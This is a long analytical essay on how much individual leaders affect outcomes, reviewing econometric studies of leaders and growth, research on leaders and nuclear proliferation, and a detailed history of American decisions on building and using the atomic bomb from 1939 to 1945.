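The shuffling is necessary because terms in office can seem to explain a great deal by chance. When Berry and Fowler shuffled the terms of American mayors, the shuffled terms still appeared to explain 61 per cent of the variation in employment. Cities differ, and their economies rise and fall over several years, so almost any division of time into terms will match some of that variation.

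Berry and Fowler used national growth figures from 1876 to 2010. Leaders' real terms appeared to explain 27.5 per cent of the variation in growth, compared with an average of 24.4 per cent for shuffled terms. Only 3 of 1,000 shuffles explained more than the real order. This is stronger statistical evidence than leaders' deaths provide, and the estimated effect is nearly the same size, at about 1.5 percentage points of growth for a leader one standard deviation above average.

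Berry and Fowler also put the leaders' share of the variation in growth within countries at about 24 per cent. This figure is a ratio of standard deviations, with 1.5 points for leader effects and 6.0 points for growth within countries. Researchers usually divide variation between causes by variance, and on that measure leaders would account for only about 6 per cent. On either measure, most of the variation in growth comes from other sources.

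The shuffling test has a weakness that the study of deaths avoids. If voters remove leaders after years of low growth, terms in office will correlate with growth even when leaders have no effect. But Berry and Fowler found that the link between growth and turnover was weak. In simulations with that much turnover and no leader effects, the test wrongly detected an effect 5.5 per cent of the time, close to the intended 5 per cent.

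They in turn argue that studies of deaths may pick up disruption from a sudden change of power. Jones and Olken had anticipated this objection and found broadly similar results when they also left out the following year or two. The designs have different weaknesses, so their agreement on the size of the effect makes that estimate more credible.

They agree less about political systems.

| Study | Evidence | Autocracies | Democracies |
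|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Olken | 57 deaths in office, 1945–2000 | Clear effect | No effect detected |
| Easterly and Pennings | Growth under individual leaders, 1951–2014 | Standard deviation between leaders of 1.35 points | Standard deviation between leaders of 1.04 points |
| Berry and Fowler | Shuffled terms in office, 1876–2010 | Some evidence of an effect | Little evidence of an effect |

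The difference between 1.35 and 1.04 is too small to be statistically reliable. Easterly and Pennings also found that democratic leaders made up 27 per cent of their sample but 36 per cent (16 of 44) of the leaders with clear contributions. They attribute this to noise, which is almost twice as large in autocracies and hides leaders' effects. The studies may also disagree partly because they classify countries differently. Easterly and Pennings group autocracies with countries that moved in and out of democracy, while Berry and Fowler treat these countries separately and find strong evidence of leader effects there. The evidence suggests that leaders have larger effects where they face fewer constraints, but it does not show that democratic leaders are irrelevant.

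The same study covers American governors and mayors. Governors affected state revenue, federal aid and property crime, but there was little evidence that they affected income or employment. Removing the average difference between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed the results for public finance and crime, so party did not explain them. Mayors had no detectable effect on their cities' economies. These results may mean that leaders have the most influence over what they control directly. That probably includes the budget of a government weapons programme, but it may not include the safety of a technology that many private firms are building.

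The method is easy to apply elsewhere because the only information it needs about leaders is when they served. Smith and Gray extended it to pre-modern rulers in *Looking for Leadership in Historical Context*. To apply it to a new technology, researchers would still need an outcome measured consistently over many changes of leader.

### Do strong leaders raise growth?

Evidence that autocrats have larger effects might suggest that countries should give leaders more freedom to act. Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, tested this idea with data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. They broadly defined an autocrat as any leader whose country scored below 6 on the Polity scale.

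They estimated average growth under each autocrat and counted how many did significantly better or worse than the average for all countries and years. By chance alone, about 2.5 per cent would look unusually good and 2.5 per cent unusually bad. The actual figures were 3.3 and 6.8 per cent. Only the excess of bad autocrats was too large to attribute to chance.

This comparison attributes everything that happened during a leader's time in office to that leader. Autocrats may have governed more countries with poor prospects, which would make bad autocrats look common even if they did little harm. Berry and Fowler's simulations also show that ordinary tests identify too many leaders with statistically significant effects when growth in one year resembles growth in the year before. That could inflate both figures, although it would not explain why one is twice the other.

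Rizio and Skali partly addressed this by comparing growth before and after each of the unusual autocrats took power. Growth under the successful ones was no different from before, so they seem to have benefited from growth that was already under way. Growth fell after the unsuccessful ones took office. This makes it harder to attribute the poor growth to the countries alone, although a crisis could both bring an autocrat to power and depress growth afterwards.

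Freedom to act therefore seems to have increased the harm from bad leaders more than the benefit from good ones. If the same is true of technology, removing constraints on a leader to speed up decisions would be risky. Economic growth happens slowly, however, and a leader can often correct an economic mistake later. Delay may do more harm in an emergency, and none of these studies measures how quickly a leader decides.

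### Education as a measure of competence

None of these tests shows whether competence explains the differences between leaders. The studies that try most directly to answer this question use education, the usual proxy for competence.

In *Do Educated Leaders Matter?*, Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2011) collected data on more than 1,000 leaders between 1875 and 2004. They extended the study of deaths in office to a larger set of leadership changes caused by natural death or terminal illness. They confirmed that leaders affect economic growth and found that growth was higher under more educated leaders.

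The blog post *Do educated leaders matter?* (2011) reports that growth fell by an average of 0.713 percentage points when a leader with a postgraduate qualification, such as a doctorate or a law degree, left office in this way, and by 0.05 points when a leader without one did. The difference of about 0.66 points is a little less than half of the effect that Jones and Olken estimated for a leader one standard deviation better than average. If the result is right, education captures a meaningful part of what makes leaders differ, but far from all of it.

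Comparing the same country before and after a change of leader gives stronger evidence than a simple correlation between education and growth, because a lasting advantage such as good schools cannot explain the drop. According to Berry and Fowler, Besley and colleagues also found that growth fell when a less educated leader replaced a more educated one and rose when the replacement was more educated. The disruption caused by a sudden change of leader would explain a fall in growth but not a rise.

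Although the timing of the deaths is random, leaders' education is not. A leader with a doctorate may also come from a wealthier family, know more foreign officials or favour different economic policies. Any of these could affect growth even if the leader is no better at judging advice or carrying out decisions. Conversely, a charismatic guerrilla commander without a degree might be very good at choosing managers. To show that education itself mattered, researchers would need to compare leaders who were alike in these other ways.

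Besley and Reynal-Querol, in *Do democracies select more educated leaders?*, studied more than 1,400 leaders between 1848 and 2004 and found that democracies were about 20 per cent more likely to select highly educated ones. This may help explain why several studies find that changing leaders has little effect in democracies. Berry and Fowler suggest that democracies may select good leaders so consistently that the differences between them matter less. If so, competence could be very important even where statistical tests find no leader effect, because voters and parties have already screened out candidates who would have done badly.

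Even a perfect measure of economic competence might not predict how well a leader governs technology. A finance minister who becomes president may judge advice on inflation well but not know which physicist to believe. Leaders also get repeated feedback on growth but may decide only once whether to start a weapons programme. General ability probably helps with both, but studies of growth can't measure how much it helps with technology.

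### Leaders and nuclear weapons

Research on the spread of nuclear weapons comes closer to the governance of a transformative technology. In *When Leaders Matter*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz (2015) examined whether leaders' experiences before taking office affected their countries' pursuit of nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000. They found that former rebels were more likely than other leaders to pursue nuclear weapons, after accounting for features of the country and its security. They argue that this is because former rebels value national independence more and are less willing to rely on an ally for protection.

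Mao Zedong fits the pattern, since he led a guerrilla army for years before China began its bomb programme. But rebels often come to power in countries with violent politics, hostile neighbours or a recent history of foreign rule, all of which could make a nuclear weapon attractive to any leader. Statistical controls can remove only the differences that researchers have measured. The design is therefore weaker than that of the studies of leaders' deaths, although its outcome is much more relevant.

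In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jacques Hymans (2006) also uses leaders' personal characteristics to explain decisions to seek nuclear weapons. He analysed speeches by leaders of France, Australia, Argentina and India to establish how they saw their nation relative to its main rivals. The leaders most likely to want nuclear weapons were those he calls "oppositional nationalists", who saw a rival as fundamentally hostile and their own nation as its equal or superior. He argues that fear and pride together drive these leaders to seek the bomb. The explanation is not circular, because he identified their attitudes from speeches rather than from the nuclear decisions.

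Both of these leader effects concern what leaders want, so neither is evidence about competence. A former rebel or an oppositional nationalist could be able or inept. Leaders who want a weapon will presumably give its development a lot of attention, so the two explanations suggest that political attention to a technology depends partly on who holds office, and that this attention may go into building the technology.

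Hymans's later book, *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), deals with leadership capacity more directly. Nuclear knowledge and equipment had spread widely, yet at least half of the weapons projects that began after 1970 had definitively failed, and most successful ones had taken much longer than expected. Hymans blames political interference by rulers in many developing countries, which undermined the professionalism of their scientists and engineers. His main case studies are Iraq, China, Yugoslavia and Argentina. Despite Saddam Hussein's strong interest, Iraq had not built a weapon when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted its programme.

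This is evidence that more attention from the top does not always speed a project up. A ruler who demands quick results and appoints loyal but unqualified managers may do more damage than one who leaves the scientists alone. The slowdown also happened partly because export controls became tighter and because the countries that started later were often poorer than the first nuclear powers. Detailed histories can show that interference delayed a particular decision, but with so few projects it is hard to say how much of the overall delay it caused.

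The small number of cases limits all this research. Only ten countries are known to have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later gave them up. A programme usually continues under several leaders, so there are far fewer decisions to start one than there are years of data. Jones and Olken needed 57 leaders' deaths to detect an effect on growth, and one of their two main tests still narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. With nuclear programmes, reclassifying a few leaders could change the result. The wartime bomb programmes add useful detail, but too few cases to solve this problem.

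The rulers Hymans describes interfered in their nuclear projects and managed them badly, but their failure left fewer countries with nuclear weapons, which anyone trying to prevent proliferation would welcome. None of the studies above compares how well different leaders negotiated limits on a technology, kept to them and prevented accidents, so they cannot show whether able leaders are better at controlling it.

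## The Manhattan Project: attention and the building of the bomb, 1939–1945

The studies of national leaders cover hundreds of people but do not follow any single decision from the first warning to the result. Historians can trace the decisions behind the American atomic bomb almost month by month. They know who thought a bomb was possible, when the president heard about it and what he did next, so they can ask at each step whether the programme lacked attention from political leaders, competent management or information about the physics.

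### The slow start

Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in August 1939, but the president did not hear of the letter for about two months. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history for the US Department of Energy, recounts that Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt, presented it to him on 11 October. The war in Europe was taking up most of Roosevelt's time. He was noncommittal at first and worried about the money, but Sachs won him over at breakfast the next morning. Until then the letter had lacked the president's attention, which a personal friend secured in two conversations.

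Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. On 1 November it recommended buying four tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for experiments by the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard at Columbia University. They wanted to build a "pile", an early nuclear reactor, in which graphite would slow neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms, releasing more neutrons. The first money, $6,000, came in February 1940. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account, reproduced by Atomic Archive, the committee's other recommendations were general or came to nothing, and its next meeting was on 28 April.

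The work went slowly even though the president had approved it by this time. But Fermi himself saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939, so a more energetic chairman who consulted him would have heard little reason to hurry. The slow pace is therefore weaker evidence of bad management than it seems.

The reason to hurry came from Britain. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits most readily, and separating it is extremely difficult. A French physicist had estimated in 1939 that a bomb would need as much as 44 tons of material. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated how much would be needed if fast neutrons split nearly pure uranium-235. Their answer, as Ord recounts, was "something like a pound or two". This was too low, but it meant that an aircraft could probably carry a bomb. Popp, de Klerk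 and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, note that Frisch and Peierls apparently wrote their memorandum in a few days. Lack of money therefore cannot explain why nobody in the American programme had done the same calculation.

According to Ord, the Americans overlooked this design for two years. Gosling judges them less harshly. In his account, physicists already knew by 1940 that a bomb would need fast neutrons, since with slow ones the metal would blow itself apart too early, but they had no enriched uranium-235 to experiment on. If Gosling is right, the Americans had identified the problem but not solved it, and the British showed that theory alone could solve much of it.

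In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution in Washington, persuaded Roosevelt to create a National Defense Research Committee. The meeting took less than ten minutes. The new committee took over the Uranium Committee, which gave uranium research better access to money and to the White House. But Bush barred foreign-born scientists from the Uranium Committee for security reasons. That excluded Fermi and Szilard, who had attended its April meeting. Uranium also had to compete with radar and anti-submarine warfare, which were more likely to be useful soon.

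By early 1941 Ernest Lawrence, who directed the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, was complaining about the pace. Another physicist, Karl Compton, warned Bush that Briggs was moving too slowly and that the British were ahead. Bush made Lawrence an adviser to Briggs and asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review. The review panel, under Compton's brother Arthur, reported in May that a bomb was possible but certainly not before 1945. The report considered bombs only in connection with slow neutrons. A second review in July added an engineering assessment and was no more encouraging.

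The panel was right about the date, although its physics was incomplete. Bush wanted to know whether uranium would help in a war that the United States might soon join, and two groups of distinguished scientists had given him little reason to think it would.

### The British report

A few days after the second review, Bush and his deputy James Conant, the president of Harvard University, received a draft report from Britain's MAUD Committee. MAUD was a code name for the group that had followed up Frisch and Peierls's work. The report concluded that 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would produce an enormous explosion, and that a bomb small enough for existing aircraft could be ready in about two years.

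Briggs kept the MAUD report from American scientists, but his superiors had seen it, which complicates the story that he blocked it. According to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, Bush and Conant "immediately went to work". They brought Fermi and the chemist Harold Urey into senior positions and asked for a third academy review, this time with specific questions about critical mass (the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction) and destructive power.

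Ord writes that Briggs withheld the report for five months. Five months from July would run past Roosevelt's decision in October, so the figure can be right only if Briggs had an earlier text. He may have had one, since the Nuclear Museum's *MAUD Committee Report* dates the document to March 1941.

Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, came to the United States in the late summer to find out why nobody had replied. Oliphant convinced Lawrence, Lawrence convinced Arthur Compton, and the chemist George Kistiakowsky convinced Conant, according to passages from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* that the blogger fiefoe (2021) copied out under the same title. Conant had been one of the obstacles. In September 1941 he admitted that he had urged Bush to put uranium research aside until the war was over (Nuclear Museum, *Moving Forward*, 2014).

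Conant, who received the official copy of the MAUD report on 3 October, later said that Lawrence's and Compton's views "counted heavily with Bush" but that the report was "more significant". If he was right, Oliphant sped up a change of policy that was already under way, and what had been missing was a credible technical case.

Bush took that case to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, without waiting for the third review. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible, but not to go beyond research and development without further permission. Roosevelt also said he could find the money. In November, the academy's panel confirmed the main British conclusions and estimated that separating enough uranium would cost between $50 million and $100 million.

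Both cost estimates were far too low. The MAUD Committee had estimated that a plant able to make ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, but by Ord's calculation the American plants cost more than 40 times as much. Better information about the physics helped persuade Roosevelt to support the project, but he might have changed his mind if he had had a more accurate estimate of the cost.

### Two years of delay, or three?

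Ord describes the American programme as stuck for three years in a "badly run, resource-poor committee". He dates serious commitment from September 1942, after which spending rose from $15 million over the previous three years to $1.8 billion over the next three.

The contrast in spending exaggerates the loss of time, because building a bomb was always going to cost much more than working out how to build one. About two-thirds of the money was spent building facilities. Even a very attentive government could not have built the main plants before scientists knew how to separate uranium or produce plutonium. But early research was short of money too. All the scientific work cost about 8 per cent of the total, or roughly $146 million, which is nearly ten times what the whole programme spent in its first three years.

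"Stagnation" reasonably describes the first two of Ord's three years, up to October 1941, but not the third. On 6 December 1941, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Conant announced what the Smyth Report (Atomic Archive copy) calls an "all out" effort. Briggs remained chairman of the uranium section, but Lawrence, Arthur Compton and Urey now ran the main research programmes. In March 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible in 1944, and the president replied two days later that time was "very much of the essence". That summer the programme's proposed budget for 1943 was about $84 million.

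Ord also names Bush, along with Briggs, as "very influential in blocking acceleration" of the programme. There is some basis for this before July 1941. Bush kept supporting Briggs's committee after Lawrence had complained about it, and his rule on foreign-born scientists excluded some of the people who knew most about the subject. He also began by asking broadly whether uranium research was worthwhile, and asked for an estimate of the critical mass only after the British had calculated one. But he commissioned two reviews, and it would be unfair to blame him for believing them. After the British report arrived, he probably did more than any other official to speed up the work.

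In McConnell and 't Hart's terms, Bush's early caution was calculated inaction. Briggs came closer to inadvertent inaction when he filed the report, because this kept a warning from the people who could have used it.

Gosling's more favourable picture of Bush is not fully independent of Ord's sources, because both draw on *The New World* (1962), the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. Ord takes his spending figures from it, and Gosling uses it for his account of the two disappointing reviews, as the notes in Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* show. Hewlett and Anderson had access to classified files, but The President and the Bomb's *Hewlett and Anderson 1962* treats their work as a "first draft" that commission officials could modify. Official historians may also tend to judge officials gently. Even so, the dates are hard to reconcile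 with the idea that Bush obstructed the programme until September 1942.

### Groves as a manager

The new commitment did not immediately produce good management. In the summer of 1942 the Army took over much of the work and put Colonel James Marshall in charge. Marshall was cautious and delayed buying an excellent site in Tennessee while he studied it further. The scientists wanted him to buy it at once, and nobody had clear authority to settle such disputes.

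On 17 September the Army gave overall command to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had directed the construction of the Pentagon. Within two days Groves had moved to acquire the Tennessee site and secured a higher priority for the project's materials. He also recognised the ability of Marshall's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, and made him his chief aide.

This is unusually direct evidence that a manager's competence mattered, because Roosevelt already supported the project and the physics cannot have changed much in a few days. The Army could also judge Groves's ability from his earlier work, so the claim that he was competent doesn't depend on the bomb's success. But Groves also had more authority than Marshall. A wartime report at the National Security Archive records that a conference on 23 September created a Military Policy Committee to oversee the project, with Groves "in executive charge".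 This clearer chain of command may explain some of the improvement.

Groves was willing to commit money before the science was certain. In November 1942 he and Conant recommended skipping pilot plants and building full-scale plants for three of the four methods of producing bomb material. He wanted the chemical company DuPont to build the plutonium plant, although its managers thought mass production by 1945 was unlikely. On 1 December Groves told DuPont to begin design and construction, a day before Fermi's pile in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

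Groves did take some risks seriously. He commissioned a final outside review before going ahead. When he learned that Arthur Compton was building the experimental pile in the middle of Chicago, he and a group of scientists spent several days examining the danger and concluded that it was small. Compton had started without telling him, so this safety check came after construction had begun.

Groves and Conant dropped the fourth method, which used centrifuges to separate uranium. Ord regards this decision as one of the programme's few mistakes. After the war, small American and Soviet teams made centrifuges work using engineering techniques that already existed, and the centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. In Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*, a novelist who once worked for the physicist Edward Teller recalls him saying that a bad decision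 by Groves in 1942 had cost more than half a billion dollars and prolonged the war by about a year.

That recollection of a lunchtime conversation is weak evidence for such a large claim. Gosling records that severe vibrations kept breaking the test centrifuges, and Conant had expected to abandon them before the November meetings. A manager who stops a failing line of research will sometimes stop work that another team could have saved.

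On 28 December 1942 Roosevelt approved a plan that would cost about $500 million. Gosling considers this decision inevitable after the earlier ones. Roosevelt had supported the programme under both Briggs and Groves, so his attention alone cannot explain why it sped up so much. He and his advisers also needed to find someone who could run it, which took almost three years.

### Political commitment in five countries

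Other governments also had some interest in a bomb, and comparing them helps show how much political commitment could achieve. Ord diagrams the requirements with "and" and "or" branches. A country needed the basic ideas of fission and a chain reaction, a major political commitment, and a working bomb. The bomb could use either uranium-235 or plutonium, and each had further requirements. On this account, political commitment was necessary but could not make up for another missing requirement.

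| Country | Political commitment | Other important obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Minor from 1939, major from 1942 | No sound theory of a uranium bomb until the British shared theirs |
| Britain | Moderate from 1940 | Too little industrial capacity in wartime; a wrong measurement of graphite |
| Germany | Moderate from 1939 | A wrong measurement of graphite; inefficient reactor designs; the loss of many physicists |
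| Soviet Union | An official programme from 1939, low priority from 1941, moderate from 1943 | Little uranium; a mistaken reactor design until spies supplied better information |
| Japan | Moderate from 1941 | Little uranium |

Germany's program shows most clearly that early commitment was not enough. In 1939 the German government took fission more seriously than the American government did, and by July 1940 German physicists had worked out that a reactor could produce material for a bomb. But they measured graphite wrongly and never checked the result. They then depended on heavy water, a scarce alternative from a single plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. They also arranged the uranium in layers and did not try a more efficient lattice until February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

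More money might not have corrected these errors, because the physicists did not know they had made any. Britain made the same mistake about graphite and learned of it from the Americans, who learned from the British how a uranium bomb could work. Cooperation gave each government information that its own attention had not produced.

Political commitment also depended on scientific advice. After the war Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German programme, realised that an experiment in April 1942 had provided strong enough evidence to justify a much larger effort. The physicists never made that case to the government. Popp and colleagues add that the government never asked the physicists for an assessment on which it could base a decision. It is therefore hard to say whether German leaders neglected the bomb or simply responded to what they heard.

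Popp and colleagues also weaken Ord's claim that Germany's spending on V-2 rockets shows it had the industrial means to build a bomb. They estimate that the V-2 programme cost about 2 billion marks, or roughly $800 million at the 1940 exchange rate, less than half the cost of the Manhattan Project. That would have covered the American plutonium plant, which cost about $390 million, but not the much larger plants for separating uranium. They conclude that Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had started an aggressive programme by about mid-1940, but that it could not have built a uranium bomb.

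The American success does not prove that a similar commitment would have worked elsewhere. The United States had plenty of industry and many refugee scientists, and it was not being bombed. It could pursue several expensive methods at once, so a mistake in one did not end the programme. At its height in 1944 the project took about 0.4 per cent of national output, and its total cost equalled only nine days of American war spending.

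### How much time was lost

The programme could have lost at most 24 months between Roosevelt's first approval in October 1939 and his decision in October 1941. The real loss must be smaller, because scientists could not have done all the work sooner.

Plutonium shows most clearly how little sooner an attentive government could have acted. It forms in a reactor from the common type of uranium, and chemists can separate it fairly easily. Glenn Seaborg's team at Berkeley identified it in February 1941 and showed by May that it splits more readily than uranium-235. Before then, no one could have been confident that a plutonium plant was worth building, so even a perfectly attentive government could have committed to this method only five to eight months before October 1941. More money might have led to an earlier discovery, since American physicists had worked out the theory in May 1940, but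 nobody knows how much earlier.

The decision to build a uranium bomb could more plausibly have come earlier, because the crucial step was a calculation. If a better-run American committee had reached Frisch and Peierls's result when they did, in February 1940, and checked it in about eight months, Roosevelt could have heard the case in October 1940, a year before he did. That would have been roughly twice as fast as the British, whose MAUD Committee reported 17 months after Frisch and Peierls's memorandum.

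| Point from which the delay is counted | Months before October 1941 |
|---|---|
| Roosevelt first approves research (October 1939) | 24 |
| A faster committee makes the case for a uranium bomb (October 1940, hypothetical) | 12 |
| Seaborg's team identifies plutonium (February 1941) | 8 |
| The team shows how readily plutonium splits (May 1941) | 5 |
| Bush receives the British draft (July 1941) | 3 |

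The avoidable delay was therefore plausibly 3 to 12 months. An earlier decision might not have brought the bomb forward by the same amount. The United States was at peace until December 1941, and even in October Roosevelt would not authorise production. But the uranium plants had produced enough material for only one bomb by mid-August 1945, so each month gained in starting them would probably have brought the bomb forward by almost a month. If between half and all of the avoidable delay postponed the bomb's completion, the first bomb came about six weeks to a year later than necessary.

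Ord judges that individuals may have shifted the date by "up to a year or more". Reaching a year, the top of this range, requires adding together the failings of Briggs, Bush and the physicists who missed the calculation. Oliphant's visit probably saved much less than a year, since Bush already had the draft and the official copy arrived soon afterwards. Popp and colleagues are closer to Ord, and think a well-organised and well-funded programme could have finished the groundwork of 1939 to 1942 much faster. Delays after October 1941, including the slow summer under Marshall, could also add to the total.

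The estimate would be much larger if it were measured against an America with no British help at all. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States would then have produced a bomb during the war. Groves contradicted himself, calling British assistance "helpful but not vital" but also writing that without British interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima.

### Whether an earlier bomb would have been better

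Having the bomb even a few months earlier would have mattered in 1945. The war in Europe lasted until May, and American firebombing killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single raid in March. A bomb at the start of the year might have ended the fighting sooner and saved many lives. But it might also have destroyed a German city without bringing about a surrender, adding to the deaths.

The effects on cooperation are just as uncertain. An earlier bomb would have given the Soviet Union earlier proof that the technology worked. It would also have left less time to consider how to control nuclear weapons, since the physicist Niels Bohr did not take his proposal for involving the Soviet Union to Roosevelt until 1944. Briggs's slowness was a failure if the aim was to build a weapon quickly, but people who wanted more time to prepare for nuclear weapons might not regret it.

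A more basic objection is that American leaders were racing against a programme that hardly existed. By June 1942 Albert Speer, the German minister of munitions, had concluded that an atomic bomb was not worth pursuing, and he backed the V-2 instead. Popp and colleagues argue that a German bomb programme "was never started". If so, the Manhattan Project was not needed to stop Hitler from using a nuclear weapon, and its main effect was to bring such weapons into the world sooner.

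Without a war and the fear of Germany, Congress would have been less willing to pay for such an expensive and uncertain project, and the bomb could have taken years longer to build. If the first bomb had come after Stalin's death in 1953, the United States and the Soviet Union might have had a better chance of agreeing on limits. This is speculative, because Britain and the Soviet Union had their own programmes and either might have gone ahead. Still, Einstein came to regret his letter, and said in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing".

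Ord replies that the race was reasonable given what people knew at the time. German chemists had discovered fission, and the German army had a secret nuclear project by spring 1939. Frisch later explained that the idea of a bomb was "reasonably obvious", so German scientists had very probably thought of it too. Ord concedes that the race had predictable drawbacks, since signs of American work slightly accelerated the German programme.

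His defence of the race is strongest for the decision of October 1941. Speer had not yet turned the bomb down, so even excellent spies could not have reported it. The defence is weaker for December 1942, when Roosevelt approved the $500 million plan six months after Speer's decision. The Allies had made surprisingly little effort to find out what the Germans were doing, although they thought the Norwegian heavy water plant important enough to sabotage. They gave much less attention to checking whether Germany was building a bomb than to building their own, even though the fear of a German bomb was their main reason for the project.

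Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) claims that by the summer of 1942 the British had good evidence that German nuclear work was still experimental, and failed to share it. An informant at the Norwegian plant had told them that its heavy water was going to only two addresses, a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig. The addresses are weak evidence for that conclusion, because a serious weapons programme could also have started in a physics institute, and a uranium bomb would not have required heavy water.

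Because they knew little about Germany's nuclear work, American scientists began to worry in late 1942 that the Germans had been running a reactor for years and could use its radioactive products to poison Allied food. By the middle of 1943 some of them were working out which substances would make the best poison and how to spread it. They stopped when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to use radioactive poisons.

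But better intelligence might not have stopped the bomb. Rhodes, in the passages that fiefoe copied, sees signs in Bush's memorandum that Roosevelt worried less about Germany than about the long-term consequences of such a decisive weapon. A president who thought that some country would eventually build one had a reason to continue whatever Germany did. But many of the scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb, and Ord thinks that some might have left if they had known that Germany had given up in 1942.

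Later events suggest that few would have. During 1944 an American intelligence mission called ALSOS began to find that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, at the end of that year because he no longer saw a reason for the work, but almost all of his colleagues stayed.

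## The Manhattan Project: decisions on use and international control, 1944–1946

The scientists who stayed at Los Alamos had little say in what would happen to the bomb. When Roosevelt backed the project in October 1941, he reserved policy questions for a small committee of senior officials, and Bush told the scientists not to discuss them. Ord considers excluding the scientists from policy a large mistake, because they did much of the best thinking about the weapon's consequences and the politicians spent so little time on the subject.

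Roosevelt did consider who would control the bomb after the war, and he wanted it to be the United States and Britain. *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945* (Bernstein, 1975) describes two agreements he made with Winston Churchill. At Quebec in August 1943, they promised not to use the bomb against another country, or tell anyone else about it, without each other's consent. In June 1944, they agreed to seek control of the ores needed to make it. International control would have required working with the Soviet Union instead of excluding it.

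### Bohr's proposal and the Hyde Park agreement

Niels Bohr thought that the Soviet Union could build a bomb without help. If so, secrecy would not preserve the Anglo-American monopoly for long, but it would embitter relations with Moscow and lead to an arms race. Bohr wanted the American and British governments to tell the Soviet Union about the project before using the bomb, and to begin talks on controlling it. In his memorandum of July 1944, he asked for a full exchange of information and some "guarantee of common security". As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the memorandum did not explain how anyone would verify an agreement, in what order the steps would come, or what would happen to existing weapons.

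Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and old friend of Roosevelt, had already put the idea to the president that spring, in a conversation of an hour and a half. Frankfurter reported that the problem "worried him to death", meaning Roosevelt, and that Bohr could tell the British that the president was eager to explore safeguards. Churchill met Bohr in May and rebuffed him. According to Hillsdale College, Churchill allegedly said that the new bomb was "just going to be bigger than our present bombs" and would not change the principles of war. On 26 August Bohr saw Roosevelt, who seemed to agree with him, and Bohr left believing that he had changed American policy.

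About three weeks later Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, in New York, and signed an aide-mémoire, a short record of what they had agreed. *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, which encloses a copy, shows that they rejected a suggestion to tell the world about the bomb in order to reach an international agreement, and that they wanted Britain and the United States to go on developing atomic energy together after the war. A third clause, which appears in *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944), called for enquiries into Bohr's activities, because Churchill feared that Bohr would leak secrets to the Soviet Union. Bush and Groves, who were in a better position to judge, agreed four days after the meeting that there was little danger of Bohr being indiscreet, as Bush recorded in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944).

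Ord believes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt and that Churchill then blocked the plan. Churchill had the power to block it, since the Quebec agreement required his consent before Roosevelt told anyone else. Bernstein thinks that Roosevelt was never convinced and used his usual "genial deception" on Bohr and Frankfurter. Roosevelt's actions fit Bernstein's account better. He took no step towards Bohr's policy and showed no adviser any interest in it, but he did ask how Frankfurter had found out about the project. Still, he remained undecided. On 15 March 1945 he acknowledged to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that he would have to choose between secrecy and international control. He died four weeks later without choosing.

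On either account the warning reached Roosevelt, so his response is closer to what McConnell and 't Hart call calculated inaction than to a failure to notice the problem. In December 1944 he had agreed with Stimson not to confide in the Soviet Union until they could get a real concession in return. Waiting kept the bomb available for bargaining but used up time in which officials could have planned how to control it.

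Roosevelt had similar advice from inside the project. Gosling records that Bush and Conant approached Stimson in September 1944 to argue that a free country could not keep the secret for long. In a memorandum of 30 September, they estimated that other countries could catch up within four years, and recommended sharing scientific information and setting up international inspections. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Bush and Conant had persuaded Roosevelt to build the bomb, but they had much less success in persuading him to plan for its control.

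### What Truman knew

Harry Truman became president on 12 April 1945 without knowing that the Manhattan Project was building an atomic bomb. Roosevelt had told him very little about foreign affairs during Truman's three months as vice-president. Stimson briefed him fully on 25 April, writing in a memorandum that the weapon would probably be ready within four months and that one bomb could destroy a whole city. Stimson also warned that other countries would eventually make their own bombs, and that whether to share the weapon would become a "primary question of our foreign relations".

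This was a clear statement of the problem, but Zaidi and Dafoe find that little serious thought about international control followed. Truman and his advisers were trying to finish the war with Japan, settle the future of Europe with the Soviet Union and set up the United Nations. They had no time to do the planning that Roosevelt had put off.

Truman agreed to Stimson's proposal for an Interim Committee to recommend policy for when the bomb was no longer secret. The committee was meeting by 9 May, three and a half years after Roosevelt had backed the project and less than three months before Hiroshima. Bernstein reads its records as showing that members discussed how to use the bomb against Japan, but not whether to use it. Over lunch on 31 May, some of them discussed demonstrating it on an uninhabited place first. They rejected the idea because the bomb might fail, which could stiffen Japanese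 resistance, or Japan might move prisoners of war into the area. In June a panel of four scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, looked for a harmless demonstration that would make Japan surrender, and reluctantly concluded that there was none.

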